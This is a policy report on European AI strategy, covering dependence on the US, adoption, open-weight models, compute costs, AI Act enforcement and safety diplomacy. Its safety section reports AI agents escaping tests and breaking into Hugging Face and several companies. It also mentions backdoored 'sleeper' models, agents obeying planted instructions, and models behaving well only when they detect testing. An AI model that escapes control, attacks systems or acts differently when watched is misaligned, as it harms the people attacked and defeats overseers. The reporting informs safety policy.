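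A dispute with the United States over AI could also spread beyond chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today* (2026). If they had to suspend services, European companies and governments could face disruption within hours. Europe also buys American energy and relies on American military protection, and few of its governments would risk either over access to AI.

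Negele and colleagues describe the relationship as a kind of mutual deterrence, because each side could do the other so much damage. But the timing favours the United States, since a cloud cutoff would hurt Europe immediately, while American companies might not feel the lack of new lithography machines for a year or more. ASML is therefore more useful for deterring a complete and lasting cutoff than for winning an ordinary dispute about who gets a new model first.

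Europe could also use ASML to make the United States an offer. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Back to the future* (2025) suggests that Europe promise to keep restricting lithography exports to China in return for an uninterrupted supply of AI chips. This avoids a confrontation, but the United States already benefits from those restrictions and has no reason to give anything in return unless it thinks the Dutch might lift them. The Netherlands could offer something new by restricting more of ASML's older machines. China might then retaliate against European exporters, and it would have even more reason to develop its own machines.

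### Whether Europe's leverage is limited or underused

Negele and colleagues think Europe has limited leverage, partly because ASML relies on American components and retaliation is likely. They also doubt that European governments would act together. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to retaliate against economic pressure, but governments with different trading interests have hesitated to use such measures. In foreign and budget policy, a single country can block a decision, as Hungary did when it held up €18 billion of aid for Ukraine. The United States may also guard AI more closely as its military value grows, so Europe could find access harder to buy just as it becomes more important.

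The Tony Blair Institute argues that sovereignty depends on leverage and choice rather than ownership, and that Europe already has many of the bargaining chips it needs but lacks a coherent political response. The AI Office's experts also saw substantial leverage in Europe's market, industry and regulation, but they asked for a clear assessment of it, which suggests that the EU did not yet have one.

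An alliance of willing countries would partly solve the problem of disunity. The Netherlands and Germany, whose company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, could agree on a common policy without waiting for the other 25 EU governments. They would still depend on the United States for defence and cloud services.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could win a confrontation, but they think it could use access to its market to obtain specific commitments from American companies. The Tony Blair Institute's argument does not depend on winning a confrontation either. The evidence favours modest bargains in which Europe offers something American companies want and asks for equal treatment in return. Even these may become harder to strike. The European Council on Foreign Relations warned in October 2026 that a Europe dependent on America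 for chips, cloud services and the price of compute would have little leverage left in technology talks.

Hosting data centres in exchange for access to frontier AI would give Europe leverage that it does not have today. But companies can build elsewhere. Nič reports that a single site in Malaysia, due for completion this year, will have about a third of the AI capacity of all Europe, including the UK and Norway. European countries may also undercut one another by asking for less in return, unless they agree on minimum terms. A company can easily walk away before construction begins but hardly at all afterwards, so it will probably want guarantees that the host government will not raise its demands once the data centre is running.

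## The case for adopting AI without building at the frontier

Bargaining for special access matters less if Europe can buy AI as it buys other technology. Economists call AI a general-purpose technology because, like electricity or computing, it is useful in nearly every industry. Most of the gain from such a technology goes to the people who use it well, and most of the countries that electricity made richer had no part in inventing it. On this view, Europe should buy models from whoever sells the best ones and spend its money on getting them into factories, hospitals and offices.

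The history of computing supports this up to a point. From the mid-1990s, productivity grew faster in the United States than in Europe, although European companies could buy the same computers. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, found that workplaces in Europe with American owners got more out of their computers than other workplaces there, and attributed this to how the owners managed staff. So Europe fell behind partly because its companies used computers less well. But the United States also gained from making the technology, since Microsoft, Apple and Google became some of the world's most valuable companies.

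### Bruegel's early version

Bertin Martens, an economist, applied the argument to AI in Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024). The EU was then planning to upgrade nine public supercomputers, each with at most a few thousand Nvidia chips. Martens compared them with a Meta computing centre that reportedly had 600,000, worth $18 billion at $30,000 a chip. Equipping nine such centres with new chips every year would cost $162 billion a year, far more than the EU could pay.

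That sum was too high, because a developer needs one very large site, not nine, and chips stay useful for several years after better ones appear. The figure for Meta also looks wrong for a single site, because by Epoch AI's count the world's largest site had the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips four months later. At Martens's price, that many chips would have cost $6 billion, compared with EuroHPC's whole budget of €7 billion for 2021–2027.

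Martens's forecasts have held up better. He extrapolated that by 2030 a single training run would cost $60 billion and the infrastructure behind a frontier model up to $500 billion. The four largest American cloud companies are on course to spend $725 billion in 2026 alone, although that covers many data centres and the everyday use of AI as well as training. He expected even these companies to struggle to raise such sums, but so far they have managed. A site that Europe could have afforded in 2024 would be far behind the frontier today.

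Martens argues that, besides money, a frontier developer needs what he calls complementary services: a very large cloud business, investors willing to accept the risk, and above all a way to sell its models. Microsoft can put a new model into office software that companies already pay for, and Google can put one into its search engine. A European start-up has no such partner at home, so it turns to an American one. Public money can replace the investors but not the customers. Martens thinks EU officials overlooked this because they had spent 40 years subsidising telephone networks and hardware while paying little attention to digital services.

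The record since then is mixed. Martens cited OpenAI's difficulty in covering its costs as a sign that start-ups cannot easily build a business of their own, but Anthropic's revenue has since grown to roughly $100 billion a year. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google for money and computing, as he would have predicted. Mistral has at least 125 large customers, which fits his argument less well, though its revenue is still small by American standards.

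Martens wanted Europe to seek growth by using AI models behind the frontier. A company can adapt an existing model with its own data, or connect the model to company records so that it can look up answers. Either costs far less than training a frontier model. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so he expected most of the productivity growth to come from models that were no longer the newest. He asked the EU to settle quickly how it would apply its AI Act, to let start-ups work with large American companies, and to make venture capital easier to raise. He saw no need to subsidise applications, because developers were already releasing more than a dozen adapted models an hour.

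Martens accepted that this would leave Europe partly dependent on American models, but argued from a rough calculation that the dependence was tolerable. If technology companies invest €1 trillion a year in AI, and this raises GDP by 2.7 per cent, and they capture half of the gain, they would need customers in economies worth more than €70 trillion to recover the money. That is roughly the combined size of the EU, the United States and the other rich countries. The EU's own economy, at about €18 trillion, would support only about €240 billion of investment. Splitting the market would therefore hurt both Europe and the US, and Martens thought neither had an interest in doing it. In June 2026, however, the US government briefly cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. Martens had allowed for a split, in which case Europe would have to subsidise its own infrastructure to be independent.

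### The Snabe blueprint

Jim Hagemann Snabe gave von der Leyen a blueprint for putting this idea into practice on 30 November 2026. He told reporters that Europe was far behind in developing AI but could still gain a great deal from using it, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He makes ten proposals, six for sectors of the economy and four for the underlying technology, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l'Europa* describes them in the most detail.

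| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Health | Move from treating illness to preventing it, with AI supporting doctors |
| Transport | Speed up self-driving vehicles, freight logistics and secure digital systems for rail and aviation |
| Farming and food | Develop an AI "co-farmer" that helps to run the whole farm |
| Advanced manufacturing | Spread European industrial models and agents for design and production, including to small companies |
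| Defence and space | Build AI into military and space operations and strengthen European suppliers |
| Robotics | Make Europe a leader in AI that controls machines |
| AI models | Develop models for particular sectors, and world models |
| Governance | Keep control of AI systems and avoid being tied to one supplier |
| Energy and compute | Reach 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2030, using clean energy |
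| Semiconductors | Set up a European design house for the chips in machines and robots |

Snabe's main argument is that language models learn mostly from public text, which any rich company can collect, whereas AI for a turbine factory needs records that only manufacturers have. He told the Financial Times that industrial AI therefore offers more value at lower cost, as Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reported. He also sees AI as a remedy for an ageing population, since the EU could lose about 30 million workers by 2050, according to Fakti.bg.

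Europe does have an industrial advantage, but so does China, which installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59 per cent of the world total, and also has strong AI developers. Siemens, whose supervisory board Snabe chairs, is having its greatest success with its industrial AI agent in China, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. European data is also scattered among companies that may not want to help their competitors. Snabe proposes standard contracts that set out who can use shared data, who owns the resulting models and how the partners divide the benefits, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*. Such contracts would reduce the legal work, but a carmaker might still refuse to share its best production data at any price.

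Snabe estimates that Europe has 12 to 18 months to start acting. The Commission plans to take stock in March 2027, four months into that period. His estimate is a judgement about a fast-moving field, and his company would sell much of what he recommends. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into possible conflicts of interest after campaign groups complained about Snabe's appointment. He has suspended several outside roles, including a seat on Google Cloud's advisory board.

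Snabe wants public money for industrial AI where the risks are high or the returns distant, but Martens thought the market for specialised models worked well without it. Martens's evidence came mostly from software, such as shopping assistants built on ChatGPT, which a small team can make in days. A hospital system or a farm robot takes years to test and certify, so the case for public money is stronger for these products. The EU's adoption programme, Apply AI, has €1 billion, all from existing research and digital budgets, according to BusinessLIVE's *EU unveils €1bn drive to boost homegrown AI* (2025).

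### Why an adopter would want 15 per cent of the world's compute

The compute target is hard to reconcile with the rest of the blueprint. Snabe advises against competing at any cost with American and Chinese frontier models, yet he wants Europe to triple its share of the machines that train and run them. HeadTopics' *EU-Blaupause* puts the target at 36 GW by 2030, about 18 times Europe's present capacity. Schnitzer's group chose the same percentage to secure frontier access, and expected it to cost more than €1 trillion. Martens recommended adoption because it would spare Europe this kind of expense.

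At the launch, von der Leyen said that Europe needed to "speed up" in building frontier models and called access to the most advanced ones a question of geopolitical power, according to Yeni Şafak. Her remarks did not resolve the tension, which Snabe explains by saying that Europe must be strong enough in the technology to have options and keep the value it creates.

The target makes more sense if most of the compute is for inference. If AI agents do a large part of the work in offices and factories, running them will take an enormous number of chips, and a region with about 16 per cent of the world economy might well need 15 per cent of the compute. Inference can also run at many medium-sized sites near customers, whereas training a frontier model takes one huge site. But this case depends on European companies wanting to use that much AI, and Europe could end up paying much of the infrastructure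 cost of a frontier effort without getting a frontier model.

### How many European companies use AI

About 13 per cent of European businesses used AI in 2024, and the EU wants 75 per cent to do so by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mobilises €1 billion to catch up on AI*. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. Reaching 75 per cent by 2030 would take a rise of 11 points a year.

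Adoption varies widely by company size and country. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 55 per cent of large companies used AI but only 17 per cent of small ones, and national rates ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5 per cent in Romania. The most common use was analysing written text, and many companies also generated pictures, text or computer code. Few of these uses have much to do with the factories and farms in Snabe's plan.

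The United States may not be far ahead on this measure. Its Census Bureau found that about 18 per cent of American businesses were using AI at the end of 2025. That survey includes the smallest businesses and asks only about the previous two weeks, so the figure would probably be higher on Eurostat's definition. Neither survey measures how much companies gain from AI. A firm where one person summarises documents with AI counts the same as a firm that has redesigned its whole production line around AI, though only the redesign is likely to raise productivity much. Europe has an advantage here because more of its AI professionals already work in older industries.

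### Open-weight models as a fallback

An adopter that loses its American supplier can switch to an open-weight model. Martens thought this limited Europe's dependence, because so many models were free to download. The best of them are now Chinese and trail the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Models that far behind are good enough for most office work, but not for defending against hackers who have better ones.

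DeepSeek's V3 model is free, but running it takes expensive hardware. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes that eight Nvidia H100 chips hold. Eight of the later H200 chips hold about 1,130 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. At $30,000 or more a chip, those eight cost at least $240,000. A hospital group or a medium-sized manufacturer could afford that, and a smaller firm could rent a share of a server. But if the whole continent had to switch at once, there would not be enough chips. Many companies would also be renting them from American cloud providers, so they would still depend partly on American companies.

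Running a Chinese model on a European machine does not send data to China, but it carries other risks. Nobody can check what a model will do by reading its hundreds of billions of parameters. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Carelessness by developers may be the more immediate problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in the data they processed. The centre has a national interest in that result, but European testers can repeat the experiment, and more thoroughly than they could with a closed model.

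The supply of new models could also stop. Chinese companies give their models away largely to win users abroad, and they may stop once they have enough users or catch up with the Americans. Alibaba, one of the main publishers of open-weight models, kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed. The Chinese government could also decide that the weights are too valuable to export. Europeans could still use their own data to train the models they had already downloaded, and Mistral would still publish new ones if it could afford to.

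### Whether AI is like electricity

An AGI could do a factory's engineering, whereas an electricity company only supplies its power. Suppose a manufacturer pays its engineers €10 million a year and an AI supplier could do the same work at a cost of €2 million. If several suppliers compete, the price falls towards €2 million, and the manufacturer and its customers keep most of the saving. A single supplier could charge €9 million and keep €7 million of the €8 million saving.

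Competition among suppliers would not fully protect the manufacturer either. Its rivals in China and America could buy the same engineering at the same price, and the experience that used to win it orders would no longer be scarce. Europe is unusually exposed because much of its income comes from such specialised engineering.

AI companies also compete with their customers, which electricity companies rarely do. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf made programming software, OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it, and Anthropic sold its own programming tool. A supplier that wanted to move into industrial design could treat a European manufacturer the same way.

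In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra criticises a proposal by the policy writer Anton Leicht to tie European industry to the American laboratories. Leicht reasons that Europe has the data and industrial skill for this kind of AI but lacks frontier models of its own. Caffarra calls his proposal a recipe for "further capture", and she also rejects the claim that all value depends on frontier models. Her warning about capture applies to Snabe's plan wherever the sector models are American ones with European data added.

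Supporters of adoption can reply that once the turbine is designed, someone still has to build it, test it, get it certified and repair it for 30 years, and European companies have the factories and customers for that. This protection lasts as long as AI is much better at office work than at physical work, which could be years, though cheap and capable robots would end it. Open-weight models also limit what a supplier can charge. If the machine maker could get the same engineering from a downloaded model for €3 million, nobody could charge it €9 million. This limit doesn't apply to work that only the newest closed models can do.

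A European frontier developer would put the engineers out of work just as an American one would, although more of the profit and tax would stay in Europe. Snabe wants retraining, safety nets and changes to tax and welfare in place before automation spreads. About 80 per cent of the people who will be working in 2030 already have jobs, so better schools would come too late for most of them.

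## The case for putting safety and international agreement first

Plans for Europe to build frontier AI, bargain for it or buy it all assume that developers can control what they make. Many safety researchers doubt that. If nobody knows how to make AGI reliably safe, one that escapes its developers could attack European hospitals and power grids as easily as American ones, whether it was built in California or Paris. People who hold this view want Europe to focus on rules, testing and international agreements. They also worry that a new European competitor would make all developers hurry.

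Developers lost control of AI systems several times in the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models in a hacking test launched more than 700 autonomous agents, which together broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that Claude reached the internet during Anthropic's tests and attacked three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Such agents also targeted European websites, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

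These incidents show that leading companies cannot reliably confine the systems they already have. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in November that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The incidents are weak evidence that a future AGI would turn against people, because the models were taking hacking tests and Gemini guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

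### The racing argument

The argument against adding a competitor is that each additional developer makes it more likely that the leader has a close rival. A leader in that position could lose customers, investors and staff if it delays a release for long. It therefore has less time for safety work, which holds up releases and brings in little revenue.

If the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend five months testing a new model and still release it first. If a European company catches up to within two months, the leader would lose its lead by testing for that long.

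António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in September of "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. AI companies' behaviour partly supports his warning. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the idea. If each of them thinks development is going too fast and none will slow down alone, competition is the obvious explanation. They also have a commercial reason to favour a slowdown, which could preserve their lead.

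The leading developer's timetable depends on how close its nearest rival is, not on how many rivals it has, so a European developer that stays well behind would hardly affect it. In 2025 Chinese developers were closer behind the Americans than Mistral was. If they still are, Europe could give Mistral several billion euros more without causing any developer to shorten its safety tests. The argument that European investment would intensify the race therefore applies mainly to an effort that succeeds. This is a problem for supporters of a European champion, because a developer good enough to end Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers could also pressure those suppliers to move faster.

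A trailing developer can still make AI harder to control. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and nobody can recall those weights if the models turn out to be dangerous. A national champion can also change its government's position on regulation. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the largest models, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

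An agreed slowdown would also give trailing developers time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the leaders stopped all work for 90 days, a rival six months behind that kept working would still be about three months behind. If they stopped for a year, the rival would overtake them. A short pause could therefore work without Europe's developers, but a long one would need them to take part.

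### Whether a European laboratory would be more careful

Juijn and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same danger. They do not trust foreign companies to solve the problem, because those companies need to make a profit. The race is under way whether or not Europe joins, so they would rather it included a careful European competitor. Other developers could copy any safer methods that competitor found.

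How cautious a laboratory is probably depends more on who funds it than on where it is. A private European company would have investors much like those of its American rivals, and Mistral has some of the same ones. A public laboratory could work more slowly because it would not have to sell anything. But governments that had spent €30 billion would want to show voters results, and might find it hard to halt a project they had promoted for years.

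In the subtitle of their plan, Juijn and colleagues promise the EU a "seat at the table". Such a seat seems fairly easy to get, even without a frontier developer. Mistral's chief executive joined Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman at President Macron's talks on AI safety on 9 November 2026, but so did the leaders of Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, none of which has a frontier developer.

A European frontier developer would, however, give Europe something to offer in negotiations. The United States might accept limits on its own companies in return for limits on a European rival, but a European promise not to build frontier AI is worth nothing if Europe lacks the ability to build it. Europe would first have to intensify the race before negotiating an end to it, and the negotiations could fail.

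### What EU law can do about foreign models

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, already applies to American companies that sell models in Europe. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. These developers must deal with the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must also report serious incidents, monitor their most capable models after release and bring in outside experts to test them.

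Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $100 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's current rate, the maximum fine would be $3 billion. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

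So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes in October. On 6 November it wrote to both again, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies.

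The law has already given the Commission some information. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about the summer's incidents before the public knew, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of other cases from the press and still had no overall picture.

Penalties would provoke a political backlash. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law this summer, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, expects the first three to six months, four of which have passed, to shape enforcement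 for years.

The more serious limit is the law's scope. A developer's duties generally begin when it places a model on the EU market. The law firm Freshfields explains that this means first making the model available there as part of a business, even for free. According to *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, a model that a company uses only internally generally falls outside the Act unless it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Weil adds that American developers can stay outside the Act if their contracts exclude use in the EU. An American company could therefore build an AGI, use it for its own research and sell access only at home, and the AI Office would probably have no right to inspect it.

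Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers models that companies use only internally. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, identifies four legal routes by which the Act might cover them, along with objections, including an exception for research. The question became urgent after the break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's own investigation, a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role. He warns companies not to assume that such models are exempt.

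A European Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the AI Act's rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected while companies develop and test their models. On the Commission's reading, regulators can act only after an escape. That may be acceptable if the damage is a hacked company, but it would be too late if the model were an AGI that nobody could switch off.

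The penalties also work less well for internal models. A sales ban has little effect on a model that no European can buy. A fine could still hurt, because the company probably sells other models in Europe, but a court would first have to agree that the Act covered the internal one. The duty to report incidents is also uncertain. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face case but that companies may not have to report future ones.

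### Who can test the models

Regulators need people who can examine a frontier model, and Britain has invested more in them than the EU has. According to Negele and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had €46 million in funding in 2025, while the UK's AI Security Institute had £100 million, about two and a half times as much. The gap in funding for testing is probably larger still, because the AI Office also has to enforce a law that covers copyright and documentation.

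The AI Office now has about 125 staff. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. Benifei says the Office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks it is supposed to manage. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reported that the Commission wants the EU to have a dedicated capacity to evaluate models in 2027. Most independent evaluators are outside the EU, and the AI Office will join a testing network that the British institute coordinates.

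Britain has no law comparable to the AI Act, yet its institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model months before the EU's cybersecurity agency could, probably in part because of the institute's skill. An EU official conceded that such a delay could happen again.

Better testing would be cheap compared with the other things Europe is considering. Ten times the AI Office's 2025 funding would be €460 million, about 1.5 per cent of the estimated cost of a CERN for AI. Hiring testers would be harder than finding the money, since the best ones can also work for the companies they would be testing. Testing is also limited, because it can reveal a dangerous ability without showing how to remove it, and a capable model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

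### The diplomacy of late 2026

France led the first of the autumn's agreements, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, reached at a meeting on 9 November. Six countries signed it, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Only three belong to the EU. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting.

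ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signatories promised:

- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public database.
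- Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders test them and build in ways to shut them down.
- Governments will create confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- All of them will improve early warnings about serious incidents.

The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, approved of the content but said that such promises never work without regulators to follow them up. The EU at least has a regulator, and several of the promises resemble duties that the AI Act already imposes. The Call could add most where the Act is weakest, if companies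 let outsiders test unreleased models. Liability is a gap in Europe as well, because the EU dropped its planned AI liability rules.

Two weeks later, at a conference in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Arab News reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum oversight requirements, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. EU countries have 27 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, but a resolution there would not bind the United States or China. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

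The proposals that could slow frontier AI development most directly are American. Amodei's November plan would have Congress require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs. American companies are divided, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose a slowdown. Trump has called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". In September he brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

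Europe cannot decide whether the frontier laboratories slow down. Von der Leyen announced in September that she wanted to bring them together to support their efforts to do so, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). She could probably get them to attend, but a company that fears its American competitors will not stop because Brussels asks it to. A joint promise by competitors to slow down might also need approval from American competition authorities.

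### Influence without frontier AI

Countries without nuclear weapons have tried to restrain the countries that have them, with mixed results. They succeeded when they proposed something the nuclear powers already had reason to want. Ireland began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1968, largely because they did not want more countries to have the bomb. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

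By that standard, Europe's prospects are better than they were a year ago, because several leading American developers now say they want to slow down, but they aren't confident that their rivals would do the same. Europe could help build that confidence without a frontier model of its own, by training inspectors and developing tests that both sides accept. An agreement that limited compute would also need a way to count chips, and the Netherlands, as the home of ASML, could help track the machines that make them.

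An international agreement would have to include China, and Europe is not an obvious mediator. It depends on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch government already restricts the sale of chipmaking machines to China at American request. Chinese officials might trust European inspectors more than American ones, but they would have good reason to worry that the inspectors' reports would reach Washington. If Washington and Beijing refuse to agree, the safety-first position leaves Europe with good rules and testers but no control over the most dangerous models.

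## Whether Europe could pay for and power a competitive effort

Europe's economy is big enough to pay for a frontier developer, but no European institution controls that much money, and grid operators would need years to connect the data centres. In its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission estimated that frontier capability would require hundreds of billions of euros of investment and said that public finances could cover only part of it, The Record reported. One American developer, Meta, will probably make capital investments of about $125 billion (€110 billion) this year, although not all of Meta's investment goes on AI. The EU's entire annual budget is roughly €190 billion.

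### What a gigawatt costs

The price of a frontier data centre depends mostly on its electrical power, because power limits how many chips it can run. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, is holding a competition to build the gigafactories. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the cost of each site at €4–5 billion or more and require at least 120 or 150 MW, depending on the site's class. These figures give a rough European price of €27–42 billion per gigawatt.

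Monika Schnitzer's group expects 45 GW to cost about €1.3 trillion, or €29 billion per gigawatt, which is near the bottom of this range. The 2024 plan for a CERN for AI is well above it, at €52 billion for chips, buildings and connections. EuroHPC's estimate is a minimum, so the true cost is probably closer to the top of the range.

The table estimates the cost of three goals at €27–42 billion per gigawatt, with construction spread over 2027 to 2031. It assumes the price per gigawatt stays the same and leaves out the cost of staff, electricity and replacing old chips. The EU's GDP is about €18 trillion.

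| Goal | Power to build | Total cost | Cost per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site like Colossus 2 in Memphis | 1.25 GW | €34–52 billion | €7–10 billion | about 0.05% |
| One site of the size OpenAI and Meta have announced | 5 GW | €135–210 billion | €27–42 billion | about 0.2% |
| 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031 | 54 GW | €1.5–2.3 trillion | €290–450 billion | 1.6–2.5% |

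The last row starts from Europe 2031's forecast of 373 GW worldwide in 2031. Fifteen per cent of that is 56 GW, and Europe should have about 2 GW at the end of 2026. Building the remaining 54 GW would cost between one and a half and two and a half times the EU's annual budget each year, which is roughly what EU countries now spend on defence (about €380 billion in 2025).

Under current policies, Europe is on course for 17 to 21 GW by 2031, according to different versions of Europe 2031's forecast. The target therefore requires another 35 to 39 GW, at a cost of €0.9–1.6 trillion. That is still far too much for public budgets, so every serious plan for 15 per cent relies on private and largely foreign investors for most of the money.

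The target would cost much less if the world built less AI capacity. Europe 2031 relies on a forecast of 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030, which would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year if it ran constantly. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, to use about 950 TWh that year, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). Even if the AI data centres ran at half power, the two forecasts could not both be right. Fifteen per cent of the agency's total would run about 16 GW of capacity constantly, which Europe might reach with the projects it already has. But if demand were that low, developers would probably cancel some of those projects.

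### The price of one developer

A single European developer would be far cheaper than 15 per cent of the world's compute. A copy of Colossus 2 would cost €34–52 billion, but it would be behind the frontier by the time it opened, because the computing power of the largest site has been doubling every seven months. A 5 GW site is a better guess at what a developer would need around 2030. Building it would cost €27–42 billion a year, about a tenth of European defence spending.

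Electricity and staff would add relatively little to the cost. Electricity for 5 GW would cost about €3 billion a year at the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour that the CERN for AI plan assumed, and that plan's 3,000 staff would cost €1.5 billion. Replacing the chips would be much more expensive, since they last only about four years. A successful developer could pay for new chips from its revenue, but one that stayed behind the frontier would need new investors each time.

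Schnitzer's group estimated that catching up would take about €800 billion in three years, several times the cost of one 5 GW site. At the same prices, that would buy 19–30 GW. The group was presumably costing an industry that could also serve customers and run experiments on the American scale, rather than one laboratory with one very large data centre. Both estimates fit the Commission's "hundreds of billions". The money and power Europe would need depend heavily on whether it wants a single model at the frontier or an industry as strong as America's.

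### InvestAI and the gigafactories

In Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to address the funding problem by mobilising €200 billion. Warso and Keseru (2026) report in *From Frameworks to Factories* that companies and investors in the European AI Champions Initiative pledged €150 billion of this. The EU was to add the other €50 billion. The initiative has given little detail about how it will allocate or pay out the money, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it companies would have invested anyway.

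The total is also about the same as the EU's 2018 target, which was €20 billion a year for a decade from public and private sources combined, or about €200 billion. Warso and Keseru describe the total as ten times the 2018 ambition, but that ratio holds only against a single year of the target.

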